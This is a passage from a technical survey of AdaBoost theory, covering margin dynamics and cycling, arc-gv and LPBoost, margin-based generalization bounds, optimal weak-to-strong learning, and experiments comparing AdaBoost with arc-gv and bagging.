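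At $\gamma=0.1$, the factor reaches 1 when $\theta$ is about 0.1007, and the bound is uninformative above that. By the minimax theorem, some vote has a minimum margin of 0.2, so this proof guarantees only about half of the achievable margin. Schapire and colleagues mention that a slightly different algorithm can get arbitrarily close to $2\gamma$, but only if the user knows $\gamma$ in advance. They also point out that in practice the weighted errors rise over the rounds, possibly to one half. The bound remains useful only if they rise slowly.

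### Where the weights go

Because an example's weight is proportional to $e^{-A\times\text{margin}}$ and the total vote $A$ keeps growing, nearly all of the weight in a long run sits on examples whose margins are close to the minimum. The weights of those examples keep moving. Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004), in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost*, studied this by rewriting the update without exponentials. If the selected classifier has edge $r$, the next weight of an example is

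$$d_{t+1,i}=\frac{d_{t,i}}{1+r}\ \text{if the classifier is right on it,}\qquad d_{t+1,i}=\frac{d_{t,i}}{1-r}\ \text{if it is wrong.}$$

When $\rho$ is positive, a weak learner that always returns the best classifier has an edge of at least $\rho$ in every round. Every positive weight then changes in every round, so the weights cannot come to rest. (If $\rho=0$, as when one input appears with both labels, they do converge to fixed values.)

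The simplest case has three examples and three classifiers, each wrong on a different example. Suppose the weights are 0.191, 0.309 and 0.5. The best classifier misses the lightest example, so its edge is $1-2\times0.191=0.618$. The update raises the missed weight to $0.191/0.382=0.5$ and lowers the others to $0.309/1.618=0.191$ and $0.5/1.618=0.309$. These are the same three weights on different examples. After three rounds each example has its original weight again, so the cycle repeats forever. The edge in every round is $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, the golden ratio minus one. Rudin and colleagues proved that AdaBoost always converges to this cycle or to its mirror image, which visits the classifiers in the opposite order. Each round shrinks the distance to the cycle to less than half of what it was.

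The ten points are a version of the same case. Points 1 to 3 are always classified correctly or incorrectly together, as are points 4 to 6 and points 7 to 9, so each group behaves like a single example with the group's total weight. If the weak learner can return only the three members, the run continues like this.

| Round | Weight of points 1–3 | Points 4–6 | Points 7–9 | Point 10 | Minimum margin after the round |
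|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.289 | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.306 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.304 | 0.500 | 0.186 | 0.010 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.187 | 0.307 | 0.500 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| Limit | 0.191 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last row gives the limit at the stage of the cycle that matches rounds 4 and 7. The weights are close to the cycle by round 7, but the minimum margin takes longer to approach 1/3 and is about 0.31 after 30 rounds. The margin lags because the total includes the unequal votes of the first few rounds, and their share shrinks only as later votes are added. Point 10, which no member misses, loses about 38 percent of its weight in every round.

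Rudin and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for every cycle that AdaBoost converges to. The examples that keep some weight all end up with the same margin, which is the smallest in the training set. All other examples have larger margins, and their weights go to zero. This follows from the weight formula. The ratio of two positive weights returns to the same value each time the cycle repeats, and because $A$ keeps growing, this is possible only if the difference between the two margins shrinks to zero. Rudin and colleagues call the examples that keep their weight support vectors, after support vector machines, whose decision boundary also depends on only a few training examples.

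### Runs that miss the largest minimum margin

AdaBoost does not always find the best vote, however long it runs. It did for the ten points, and for years experiments suggested that it always would, but Rudin and colleagues found a counterexample with eight examples and eight classifiers. Weighting the classifiers' votes in the proportions 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 gives every example a margin of 3/8. Starting from equal weights on the examples, AdaBoost can instead fall into a three-round cycle that uses only the first three classifiers, and its minimum margin converges to 1/3.

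It stays there because the weak learner chooses classifiers using only the current weights. In every round of this cycle, the best of the three classifiers has an edge of 0.618. The best of the other five never gets above 0.603, so the weak learner never returns any of those five, although a better vote needs all eight. Some ways of breaking the ties in the first few rounds can lead to a different cycle, and from some other starting weights AdaBoost does reach 3/8.

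The minimum margin can end up lower still when the weak learner returns good classifiers instead of the best ones. In a second example by Rudin and colleagues, four classifiers each miss a different one of four examples, and a fifth misses two of them. Equal votes for the first four give a minimum margin of 1/2, and AdaBoost finds this vote if the weak learner always returns the best classifier. If the weak learner may instead return any classifier with an edge of at least 1/2, AdaBoost can cycle through the fifth, fourth and third classifiers, each with an edge of 0.618 when selected. The minimum margin then converges to 1/3.

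How far short can AdaBoost fall? Suppose every member has the same edge $r$. The average loss after $T$ rounds is then $(1-r^2)^{T/2}$, and the total vote is $\tfrac T2\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$. After many rounds, the minimum margin approaches minus the logarithm of the loss divided by the total vote:

$$\Upsilon(r)=\frac{-\ln(1-r^2)}{\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}} .$$

For $r=0.618$ this is exactly 1/3, the margin in all three of the cycles above. For $r=0.2$ it is 0.1007, the value at which the earlier bound stopped working. *Precise Statements of Convergence for AdaBoost and arc-gv* (Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies, 2006) extended the formula to edges that vary between $a$ and $b$, for which the minimum margin ends up between $\Upsilon(a)$ and $\Upsilon(b)$. The paper also constructed data sets on which a weak learner can keep its edges arbitrarily close to any chosen value.

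Gunnar Rätsch and Manfred Warmuth had already proved that AdaBoost's minimum margin is at least $\Upsilon(\rho)$ in the long run. The constructions show that this bound cannot be improved, because a weak learner whose edges barely exceed $\rho$ leaves AdaBoost with a minimum margin of almost exactly $\Upsilon(\rho)$. For small $\rho$, that is about half the best possible minimum margin. AdaBoost does better when the weak learner does better than its guarantee, as in the three-example case, where every edge is 0.618 in the long run although $\rho$ is 1/3.

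### LPBoost and arc-gv

One can also maximise the minimum margin directly. Finding the best vote is a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints:

$$\max_{\lambda,\,\theta}\ \theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\lambda_j\ge\theta\ \text{for every example } i,\qquad \lambda_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j\lambda_j=1 .$$

A weak learner may be able to return far too many classifiers to list as variables in the linear program, so LPBoost adds them one at a time. At each step, it solves the program for the classifiers added so far. The solver also returns the opposing player's solution, the example weights that make the largest edge among those classifiers as small as possible. LPBoost gives these weights to the weak learner. If the new classifier's edge is larger than the current minimum margin, LPBoost adds it and solves the program again. If the best available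 classifier has no larger edge, the vote is already optimal, because for any example weights, no vote can have a minimum margin above the largest edge.

Unlike AdaBoost, LPBoost recomputes every vote in every round. On the ten points, it returns the equal votes and the margin of 1/3 as soon as it has all three members. It also gives weight only to examples at the minimum margin, which AdaBoost does only in the limit. For data that no vote can classify perfectly, a second version lets some examples fall short of $\theta$ with a penalty. There is no known bound on the number of rounds LPBoost needs, though it usually finishes quickly.

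Breiman's arc-gv stays much closer to AdaBoost. It changes only the formula for the vote. If the new member has edge $r$ and the current minimum margin is $\mu$, the vote is

$$\alpha=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu} .$$

The first term is AdaBoost's vote. With an edge of 0.4 and a minimum margin of 0.3, that term is 0.42, and arc-gv subtracts 0.31, leaving a vote of 0.11. Arc-gv's vote is never negative, because $\mu$ can't exceed $\rho$, and $\rho$ can't exceed the best available edge.

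The arc-gv formula comes from the same bound as before. AdaBoost's vote minimizes the average loss, which bounds the share of examples with a margin of at most zero. The arc-gv formula minimizes the bound on the share with a margin of at most $\mu$. Once every margin is positive, arc-gv therefore concentrates on the examples at the current minimum, while AdaBoost still minimizes the bound at zero. After an AdaBoost update, the latest member has an edge of zero and its missed examples hold half of the weight, but after an arc-gv update its edge is $\mu$, so the missed examples hold only 35 percent in the example with $\mu=0.3$.

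Rudin and colleagues proved in the 2006 paper that arc-gv reaches the largest minimum margin, and how fast. The minimum margin itself can fall from one round to the next, which makes it awkward to follow. They used a smooth margin instead:

$$G=-\frac{1}{A}\ln\sum_i e^{-yF(x_i)} .$$

The smooth margin is always below the minimum margin, by at most $\ln(n)/A$, so the gap closes as the total vote grows. Once $G$ is positive, no round of arc-gv lowers it. Let $s$ be the first round at which $G$ is positive and $A_s$ the total vote at that point. Then arc-gv comes within $\varepsilon$ of $\rho$ in at most

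$$s+(A_s+\ln2)\,\varepsilon^{-(3-\rho)/(1-\rho)}$$

rounds. AdaBoost can handle the rounds before $s$. Take the example with $n=1000$, and suppose that $\rho$ is 0.2 and every edge in those first rounds is 0.2 as well. AdaBoost then needs 339 rounds to make $G$ positive and has a total vote of about 69. The theorem allows arc-gv another 2.5 million rounds to get within 0.05 of $\rho$, and about 700 million to get within 0.01. These are worst-case figures and say little about typical runs. What they add is a guarantee for every separable data set, which AdaBoost cannot have.

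### Do the weights always settle into a cycle?

Rudin and colleagues found in 2004 that AdaBoost ended in a cycle in every case they could analyse completely. In their experiments, it also cycled on nearly all small random data sets and on some with hundreds of dimensions. A few runs were less regular. On one small data set, they ran AdaBoost for 10,000 rounds from each of ten slightly different starting points. One run settled into a three-round cycle. Another repeated a 14-round cycle until round 9,381, when the edge of a different classifier overtook that of the usual choice and the weights began to change irregularly. When they extended this run, it drifted back to the 14-round cycle after more than 13,000 rounds and appeared to stay there. Such breaks are possible because a tiny change in the weights can change which classifier is best, which then changes the next weights a lot.

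Snedeker (2022), in *Limit Cycles of AdaBoost*, found cycles in real data sets as well, including the Iris flower measurements and others with several hundred examples. He looked at runs in which no example is misclassified twice in a row. Under a further condition on the weights, each edge determines the next by the rule $r\to1/(1+r)$. Starting from 1, this gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8, converging to 0.618, which explains why the golden ratio appears so often. Snedeker suspected that similar rules govern most cycles but did not prove it.

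In *Open Problem*, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2012) asked whether AdaBoost's weights always converge to a cycle. If they did, every question about its long-run margins would reduce to studying cycles. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, Wang (2026) proved that they do not always converge to one. The counterexample has 2,500 equally weighted starting examples and eight classifiers, and the weak learner always returns the best classifier. Under every weighting, some classifier has an edge of at least 1/5, so the weak learner's advantage over random guessing is at least 0.1. The result holds however the weak learner breaks ties. Wang developed the construction with language models, and GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key technical arguments.

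The construction combines two small problems, A and B. Problem A has four examples and four classifiers. Problem B has the same four examples and classifiers plus a fifth, easier example. Each example in the combined problem pairs one from A with one from B, which gives 20 kinds of pair. The four classifiers from A use only the A half of a pair, and the four from B use only the B half. Each pair's weight starts as the product of a weight from A and a weight from B. When AdaBoost selects a classifier, it changes only the weights from that classifier's problem. In effect, it runs the two problems separately and, in each round, advances whichever one offers the larger edge.

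After the first 140 rounds, the updates come in bursts of five, with each burst going to a single problem. On its own, each problem would approach the same cycle, in which successive bursts alternate between two sets of weights. A burst multiplies A's distance from the cycle by about 0.307 and B's by about 0.452, because the extra example slows B down. At the end of a burst, the best edge in a problem is a constant, the same for both, plus twice that problem's distance from the cycle. The problem that is further from the cycle therefore gets the next burst, and keeps getting bursts until the other is further away.

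If these rates were exactly constant and both problems started at the same distance, the bursts would go A, B, B, A, B, and then A, B, B, A, B again. In each such block, A's distance shrinks by a factor of 0.0945 and B's by 0.0920. A falls behind by almost 3 percent per block, and after about fifteen blocks it gets a burst ahead of schedule. Over a long run the two distances have to shrink equally, which fixes A's share of the bursts at

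$$\frac{\ln 0.4515}{\ln 0.3074+\ln 0.4515}\approx0.4026 .$$

If the weights converged to a cycle, the sequence of bursts would eventually repeat, since each burst that A gets moves its weights from one of the two sets to the other. A's share of the bursts would then be rational, such as 2/5. Wang proved that the share is irrational, so the weights do not converge to a cycle. If it were rational, some whole-number power of A's rate would equal some whole-number power of B's. Both rates are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Such numbers have a quantity called the norm, and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. A's rate has norm 1/2 and B's has norm 1, so equal powers would make a power of 1/2 equal to 1, which is impossible.

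The first 140 rounds bring the two problems close enough to the cycle for this argument to apply, if the pairs start with suitable weights that are all multiples of 1/2,500. To make the starting weights equal, Wang replaced each pair with the matching number of identical copies, for example 56 copies of a pair with weight 56/2,500. The run is the same because the copies of a pair always have equal weights and together behave like one example. He checked the 140 rounds and the other finite calculations with exact arithmetic on a computer.

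The margins still converge, because a margin depends on each classifier's share of the total vote since the first round, and that share is a long-run average. In Wang's example, the order of the bursts never repeats, but A's share of them converges to 0.4026. In the limit, a burst adds the same total vote to either problem, so the A classifiers end up with about 40 percent of the vote and the B classifiers with about 60 percent. Each individual classifier's share of the vote also converges.

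Belanich and Ortiz (2015) describe a general result of this kind in *Some Open Problems in Optimal AdaBoost and Decision Stumps*. If ties for the best classifier eventually stop, the averages over rounds converge, and so do the margins and the final classifier. They conjecture that ties stop on almost all realistic data, but this remains unproved. Wang's construction is weak evidence about ordinary data sets because it is so artificial, and he accepts that its direct practical implications are limited. But it does rule out explaining AdaBoost's margins by proving that every run ends in a cycle.

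## Bounds on test error from the margins

A generalization bound connects the training margins from the last section to test error, the error on new examples. It is an upper limit on test error that one can compute from the training set, and it holds with high probability over the random draw of that set.

The earliest bound on AdaBoost's test error depended on the number of members of the vote. If the weak learner picks classifiers from a class of VC dimension $d$, votes of $T$ members form a class whose complexity grows roughly as $Td$. For a vote that makes no training errors, the bound is then of order $Td\ln(n/d)/n$, which increases with every round. But in the letter-recognition experiment of Schapire and colleagues, test error fell from 8.4 percent after five trees, when training error was already zero, to 3.1 percent after 1,000 trees, which had more than two million nodes in total.

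### The 1998 bound

Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that the weak learner can return, and suppose that it is finite. Schapire and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every weighted vote $f$ of classifiers from $H$ and every $\theta>0$ satisfy

$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[yf(x)\le0]\;\le\;\Pr_{\text{train}}[yf(x)\le\theta]\;+\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{n\theta^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

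The left side is the test error, with ties counted as mistakes. The first term on the right is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$. The second term accounts for the limited size of the training set, and $O$ hides a constant factor. If $H$ is infinite but has VC dimension $d$, then $d\ln^2(n/d)$ replaces $\ln n\ln|H|$.

A larger $\theta$ shrinks the second term but brings more training examples into the first. Since the bound holds for all values of $\theta$ at once, one can pick the best value after training. The bound also holds for any vote, whether AdaBoost, bagging or some other method produced it. In this theory, AdaBoost contributes only a good margin distribution.

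The number of members does not appear in the bound because a small random sample of them approximates the whole vote $f$. Draw $N$ members at random, with replacement, each with a probability equal to its share of the vote, and let $g$ be their equally weighted vote. On any example, the expected margin under $g$ equals the margin under $f$. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws strays from its expected value, the chance that $g$'s margin exceeds $f$'s by more than $\theta/2$ is at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$, and the same limit applies to the chance that it falls short by more than $\theta/2$. For $\theta=0.5$ and $N=106$, this limit is 3.6 percent, whether $f$ has 200 members or a million.

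The proof then goes from $f$ to $g$ and back:

1. If $f$ errs on a new example, its margin there is at most 0, so $g$'s margin is almost always at most $\theta/2$.
2. There are at most $|H|^N$ possible votes $g$, and this list is fixed before anyone sees the data. With high probability, the share of examples with a margin of at most $\theta/2$ is nearly the same in the training set as among new examples, for every $g$ on the list. The gap is of order $\sqrt{N\ln|H|/n}$.
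3. If $g$'s margin on a training example is at most $\theta/2$, then $f$'s margin is almost always at most $\theta$.

Together these steps give

$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[yf(x)\le0]\le\Pr_{\text{train}}[yf(x)\le\theta]+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{N\ln|H|}{n}}\right)+2e^{-N\theta^2/8},$$

and setting $N$ to a few times $\ln(n)/\theta^2$ yields the theorem. So the complexity that matters is the number of members one has to draw to imitate the vote. Halving the margin quadruples that number, while adding more rounds does not change it.

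Schapire and colleagues described their bounds as very loose. The bounds are informative only with tens of thousands of training examples, and AdaBoost's actual test errors are much lower than the bounds. Schapire and colleagues offered the bounds as a qualitative explanation of why test error can keep falling after training error reaches zero.

### Sharper versions

In 1999 Breiman proved a bound of order $\ln n\ln|H|/(n\theta^2)$, without the square root, for votes that give every training example a margin of at least $\theta$. The square root goes away because a rule's true error rate can be estimated more precisely when the rule makes no mistakes. A rule with a true error rate of $p$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-pn}$, so seeing no mistakes rules out any $p$ much larger than $1/n$. If a rule errs on a tenth of the examples, its true error rate is uncertain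 by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Breiman argued that the minimum margin should predict test error better than the margin distribution does, because his bound was sharper and used only the minimum margin. His experiments contradicted this, and he took them as evidence against the whole margin explanation.

Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011), in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*, proved a bound that, unlike Breiman's, can disregard a few bad examples. For a share $q$ of the training examples, let $\theta(q)$ be the largest margin level such that at most a share $q$ of them lie at or below it. Thus $\theta(0)$ is the minimum margin. For each $q$, solve for the error rate $p\ge q$ in

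$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=u,\qquad u\approx\frac{8\ln(2|H|)}{n\,\theta(q)^2}\ln\frac{2n^2}{\ln|H|}.$$

The left side is the relative entropy, which measures how surprising an observed share $q$ would be if the true rate were $p$. Up to small terms, the bound is the lowest $p$ over all choices of $q$, and the equilibrium margin is $\theta(q)$ at the $q$ that gives this minimum. When $q=0$, the equation becomes $-\ln(1-p)=u$, so $p$ is below $u$, which is Breiman's rate. For other values of $q$, $p$ is at most $q+\sqrt{u/2}$, which has the form of the 1998 bound. Wang and colleagues proved that their bound is sharper than Breiman's wherever his applies.

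Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, reached a similar result without an equation to solve. If $q$ is the share of training examples with margins below $\theta$, then, leaving out the dependence on $\delta$, the test error is at most

$$q+O\big(r+\sqrt{q\,r}\big),\qquad r=\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{n\theta^2}.$$

Gao and Zhou's proof follows the one from 1998 but takes account of variance, since the frequency of a rare event fluctuates less than that of a common one. They also proved a bound that includes both the average and the variance of the margins. The average alone isn't enough, as they show with three voting classifiers that have the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0.

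All four bounds have explicit constants, so they can be compared numerically. The table assumes a class of a million classifiers and $\delta=0.01$. Every training example has a margin just above 0.5, except in the last row, where one example in a thousand has a margin of 0.05.

| Training examples | Schapire and colleagues | Breiman | Wang and colleagues | Gao and Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.35 | above 1 | 0.54 | above 1 |
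| 1 million | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 100 million | 0.0049 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 1 million, some with small margins | 0.044 | above 1 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

A value above 1 is uninformative. With 10,000 examples, the oldest bound is the best of the four because its small constants outweigh the square root. In the last row, the small margins make Breiman's bound useless and change the others by less than one percentage point.

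Gao and Zhou called their results a complete answer to Breiman's doubt. That claim is too strong, because a tighter upper bound on test error does not show what determines the error.

### Lower bounds, and a settled case

*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues, 2019) gives the first examples that limit how low a margin bound on test error can be. The simplest construction has one very common input and about $\ln|H|/\theta^2$ rare ones, each with probability $1/(10n)$. A training set of $n$ examples misses most of the rare inputs, and a learner can only guess their labels. The rare inputs are few enough that some vote over $H$ still has a margin of $\theta$ on the whole training set. Every learning algorithm therefore has a test error of order $\ln|H|/(n\theta^2)$ on some such problem.

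In a second construction, some vote with large margins has an error that includes the factor $\ln n$ from Gao and Zhou's bound. AdaBoost might not return that vote, but Gao and Zhou's bound covers every vote, so the construction still limits any improvement of the bound to a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$ in the square-root term.

Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, narrowed this gap with a better lower bound, and Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, closed it in November 2025. For a finite class, and again without the $\delta$ terms, the test error is at most

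$$q+O\!\left(\sqrt{q\,\frac{\ln(e/q)\ln|H|}{n\theta^2}}+\frac{\ln|H|}{n\theta^2}\ln\frac{n\theta^2}{\ln|H|}\right).$$

With a million examples, a tenth of them below $\theta$, the square-root term is about half of what it was. When the 1998 proof passes from $f$ to $g$, it counts the examples on which the switch hurts and leaves out those on which it helps. Larsen and Schalburg count both, and they largely cancel, which makes the bound tighter. The new bound matches the lower bound except possibly when $n$ is exponentially large in a power of $|H|$.

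A bound that is tight in the worst case can still be loose on ordinary problems. The 2020 paper found that Gao and Zhou's bound does not explain the performance of modern gradient boosters, such as those used on tabular data, and proved a more refined margin bound that does.

### AdaBoost's own error rate

Most weak learners choose from an infinite class, such as trees that split on continuous features, so the VC dimension $d$ replaces $\ln|H|$. Since AdaBoost eventually lifts every training margin above $\gamma/2$, any bound for voting classifiers without small margins also applies to AdaBoost. The table gives the leading terms for $d=10$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.1$, so $x=n\gamma^2/d=100$, with all constants set to 1.

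| Result | Factor multiplying $d/(n\gamma^2)$ | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Breiman's bound, for VC classes | $\ln(n/d)\ln n\approx106$ | 1.06 |
| February 2025 | $\ln x\,(\ln\ln x)^2\approx10.7$ | 0.107 |
| July 2026 | $\ln x\approx4.6$ | 0.046 |
| Best possible for any method | 1 | 0.010 |

The second row is due to Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*. The third is due to Høgsgaard, who proved that the error of AdaBoost is at most of order

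$$\frac{\ln x}{x}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},\qquad x=\frac{n\gamma^2}{d}.$$

The proof has to show that few training sets allow a bad vote, meaning one with margins above $\theta=\gamma/2$ on all $n$ training examples and a test error of at least $\varepsilon$. It has four steps:

1. Imagine a second sample of $m\approx\varepsilon n/2$ examples. A bad vote errs on all of them with probability at least $\varepsilon^m$. The probability that a bad vote exists is therefore at most $\varepsilon^{-m}$ times the probability that some vote has margins above $\theta$ on the whole first sample and errs on the whole second one.
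2. Pool the two samples and choose at random which $m$ examples form the second. What matters now is how many sets of $m$ examples are "wrong sets", on which some vote errs everywhere while it has margins above $\theta$ on all the rest.
3. The family of wrong sets has a VC dimension $D$ of order at most $d/\theta^2$. Suppose it can split $k$ examples in every possible way. Then for any pattern of random plus and minus signs on those $k$ examples, some vote matches the pattern with an average agreement of at least $\theta/2$. A vote is an average of its members, so its best member agrees at least as well. But classifiers from a class of VC dimension $d$ can match random signs only to order $\sqrt{d/k}$, so $k$ can't exceed order $d/\theta^2$.
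4. Sauer's lemma, which limits the size of a family with a given VC dimension, allows at most $(e(n+m)/D)^D$ wrong sets. The probability of a bad vote is then at most $2^{-m}(e(n+m)/D)^D$. This is tiny once $\varepsilon n$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $D\ln(n/D)$, which gives the rate.

Step 3 removes the bound's dependence on the number of classifiers in the vote, because a vote of any size is no better at matching random signs than a single classifier. Earlier proofs used a second sample as large as the first. Høgsgaard credits the idea for the proof to exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5.

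### A weak learner that exploits the full training set

A tighter analysis cannot remove the logarithm from AdaBoost's rate. In *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023) constructed a weak learner that meets its accuracy guarantee in every round but still leaves AdaBoost with a test error that includes the logarithmic factor.

In their construction the correct label is always $+1$. Suppose there are 30,000 equally likely inputs. A training set of 100,000 random draws misses about 1,070 of them, close to $d/\gamma^2=1000$ in the running example. AdaBoost's weights never reach zero, so the weak learner can identify from them exactly which inputs are in the training set. It then returns classifiers that beat guessing by $\gamma$ on the weighted training examples and do $\gamma$ worse than guessing on the missing inputs. The final vote gets about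 half of the missing inputs wrong, which is a test error of nearly 2 percent, although every training example has a comfortable margin.

The weak learner must also return a classifier when the weights are spread over many inputs. In that case it returns one that is right almost everywhere but wrong on a fixed set of order $d/\gamma^2$ inputs. If AdaBoost gives this classifier a large vote, the final vote errs on the fixed set, and if AdaBoost gives it a small vote, the final vote still errs on the missing inputs.

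The lower bound matches Høgsgaard's upper bound when $\gamma$ is below some constant, $d$ is at least a constant times $\ln(1/\gamma)$, and

$$c_3\,\frac{d}{\gamma^2}\;\le\;n\;\le\;e^{e^{c_4d}}$$

for constants $c_3$ and $c_4$. Below this range the bound is too large to be useful anyway, and the upper end is enormous for all but the smallest $d$. The condition that matters most is the one on $d$, because simple weak learners can have a small VC dimension.

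### One vote against a majority of several

Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, proved that the best possible rate is of order $d/(n\gamma^2)+\ln(1/\delta)/n$. No algorithm can beat this rate on every problem, even if it knows everything about the problem except the correct labels. In the running example, AdaBoost's leading term is about 4.6 times larger. Ignoring constants, AdaBoost needs about 650,000 examples to reach the 0.01 that an optimal method reaches with 100,000.

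Their algorithm runs a version of AdaBoost on many overlapping parts of the training set and combines the resulting voting classifiers by majority vote. It works because the logarithm matters only for small errors. Once $n$ reaches a constant times $d/\gamma^2+\ln(1/\delta)$, every voting classifier with margins of at least $\gamma$ on its training set has an error of at most 1/200, and the majority vote then reduces the error at the optimal rate. The algorithm uses about $n^{0.79}$ parts, or 9,200 for 100,000 examples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging achieves optimal rates with a number of random samples that grows only logarithmically, and the result carries over to bagged AdaBoost. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) reduced the number of runs to five, each on a separate part of the data, and Høgsgaard and Larsen reduced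 it to three. The guarantees for three and five runs cover only the average error over training sets.

Three runs are enough because of the way independent mistakes combine. Let $p$ be the probability that AdaBoost, trained on a fresh sample, errs on a given input. A majority of three independent runs errs there with probability at most $3p^2$. Now group the inputs by $p$, so that group $i$ has $p$ between $2^{-i-1}$ and $2^{-i}$. Each run has large margins on its training examples from group $i$, so the margin bound also applies within the group. A group where AdaBoost errs often must therefore be rare. Ignoring a small factor, its probability is at most of order $i\,2^i\,d/(n\gamma^2)$. After multiplication by $p^2\le2^{-2i}$, the group's contribution to the error is of order

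$$\frac{i}{2^i}\cdot\frac{d}{n\gamma^2},$$

and these contributions add up to a constant times $d/(n\gamma^2)$. For a single run the multiplier is $p$ instead of $p^2$, and the contributions do not shrink as $i$ grows.

Reweighting raises the margins on the examples AdaBoost has, but it can't correct for inputs missing from the training set. Larger margins can't either, since the lower bound also covers variants of AdaBoost that aim for the largest minimum margin. Resampling helps because runs on different samples lack different inputs, so a majority vote over the runs can correct many of these errors. The lower bound applies to methods that show the weak learner the full training set in every round, so it remains open whether another method could find a single optimal vote. *Boosting, Voting Classifiers and Randomized Sample Compression Schemes* (da Cunha, Larsen and Ritzert, 2024) uses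 random subsampling within one run, and its bound still has one logarithmic factor.

These results concern the worst case, and an ordinary weak learner isn't adversarial. The class it uses can also be much easier to learn than its VC dimension suggests. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) replaced $d/\gamma^2$ with the $\gamma$-VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points for which, under every labelling and every weighting, some classifier in the class has an edge of at least $\gamma$. (Their $\gamma$ is the edge, which is twice the advantage.) They proved that bagged AdaBoost has an error of order this dimension divided by $n$, where the dimension is computed with $\gamma$ reduced by a constant factor, and that no method can do much better.

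Trees with a single split on one of $k$ features have a VC dimension of order $\ln k$, so the older theory uses $\ln(k)/\gamma^2$, which is about 8,000 for 25 features and an edge of 0.02. The new bounds put the $\gamma$-VC dimension between 250 and 1,800, again with constants set to 1. For this common weak learner, the choice of complexity measure matters about as much as the logarithm that separates AdaBoost from the optimum, and possibly much more.

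## Experiments on whether larger margins lower test error

The margin bounds are too loose at ordinary sample sizes to show whether larger margins are why boosting works. Experiments could show this, but changing a boosting algorithm rarely changes only the margins. It often also changes which classifiers the weak learner returns, and it can raise the minimum margin while lowering most of the others.

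### Boosting and bagging on the same data

Schapire and colleagues took their main evidence from 20,000 images of capital letters, with 16 numerical features per image. They trained on 16,000 images and tested on the other 4,000. The weak learner was C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. A single C4.5 tree had a test error of 13.8 percent, and bagging 1,000 trees lowered this to 6.6 percent. AdaBoost reached 3.1 percent with the same number of trees, and about half of its improvement on the single tree came after its training error had reached zero.

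After 1,000 rounds of bagging, as many as half of the training examples had a margin of 1, but many others had margins near zero. AdaBoost raised every margin above 0.5 but lowered the margins of the easiest examples, so even the largest margin in its final vote was well below 1. The bounds depend mostly on the small margins, so they favour AdaBoost. The pattern was the same on satellite images and vehicle silhouettes, where both methods classified at least 99 percent of the training examples correctly, but AdaBoost had lower test error and far fewer margins near zero.

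These single runs show only a correlation. Margins and test error improve together over the rounds, but other quantities that change with the rounds might also track test error. Schapire and colleagues point out a further weakness in the comparison with bagging. The trees can differ greatly in size between the two methods, so the margins need not predict which method has the lower test error.

### Breiman's challenge

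In 1999 Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv, his variant that maximises the minimum margin, for 100 rounds with the tree-growing program CART. He pruned every tree to the same number of leaves so that neither algorithm would have more complex trees. With 16 leaves, arc-gv had larger margins across the whole distribution but higher test error on almost every data set, so he doubted that larger margins explained AdaBoost's low test error.

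Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment on five data sets. They ran 500 rounds because arc-gv's margins were not clearly larger before then, and they averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. Test errors are in percent, and depth is the length of the longest path from a tree's root to a leaf.

| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Depth, AdaBoost | Depth, arc-gv |
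|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 3.46 | 7.69 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
| DNA splice sites | 3.18 | 3.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

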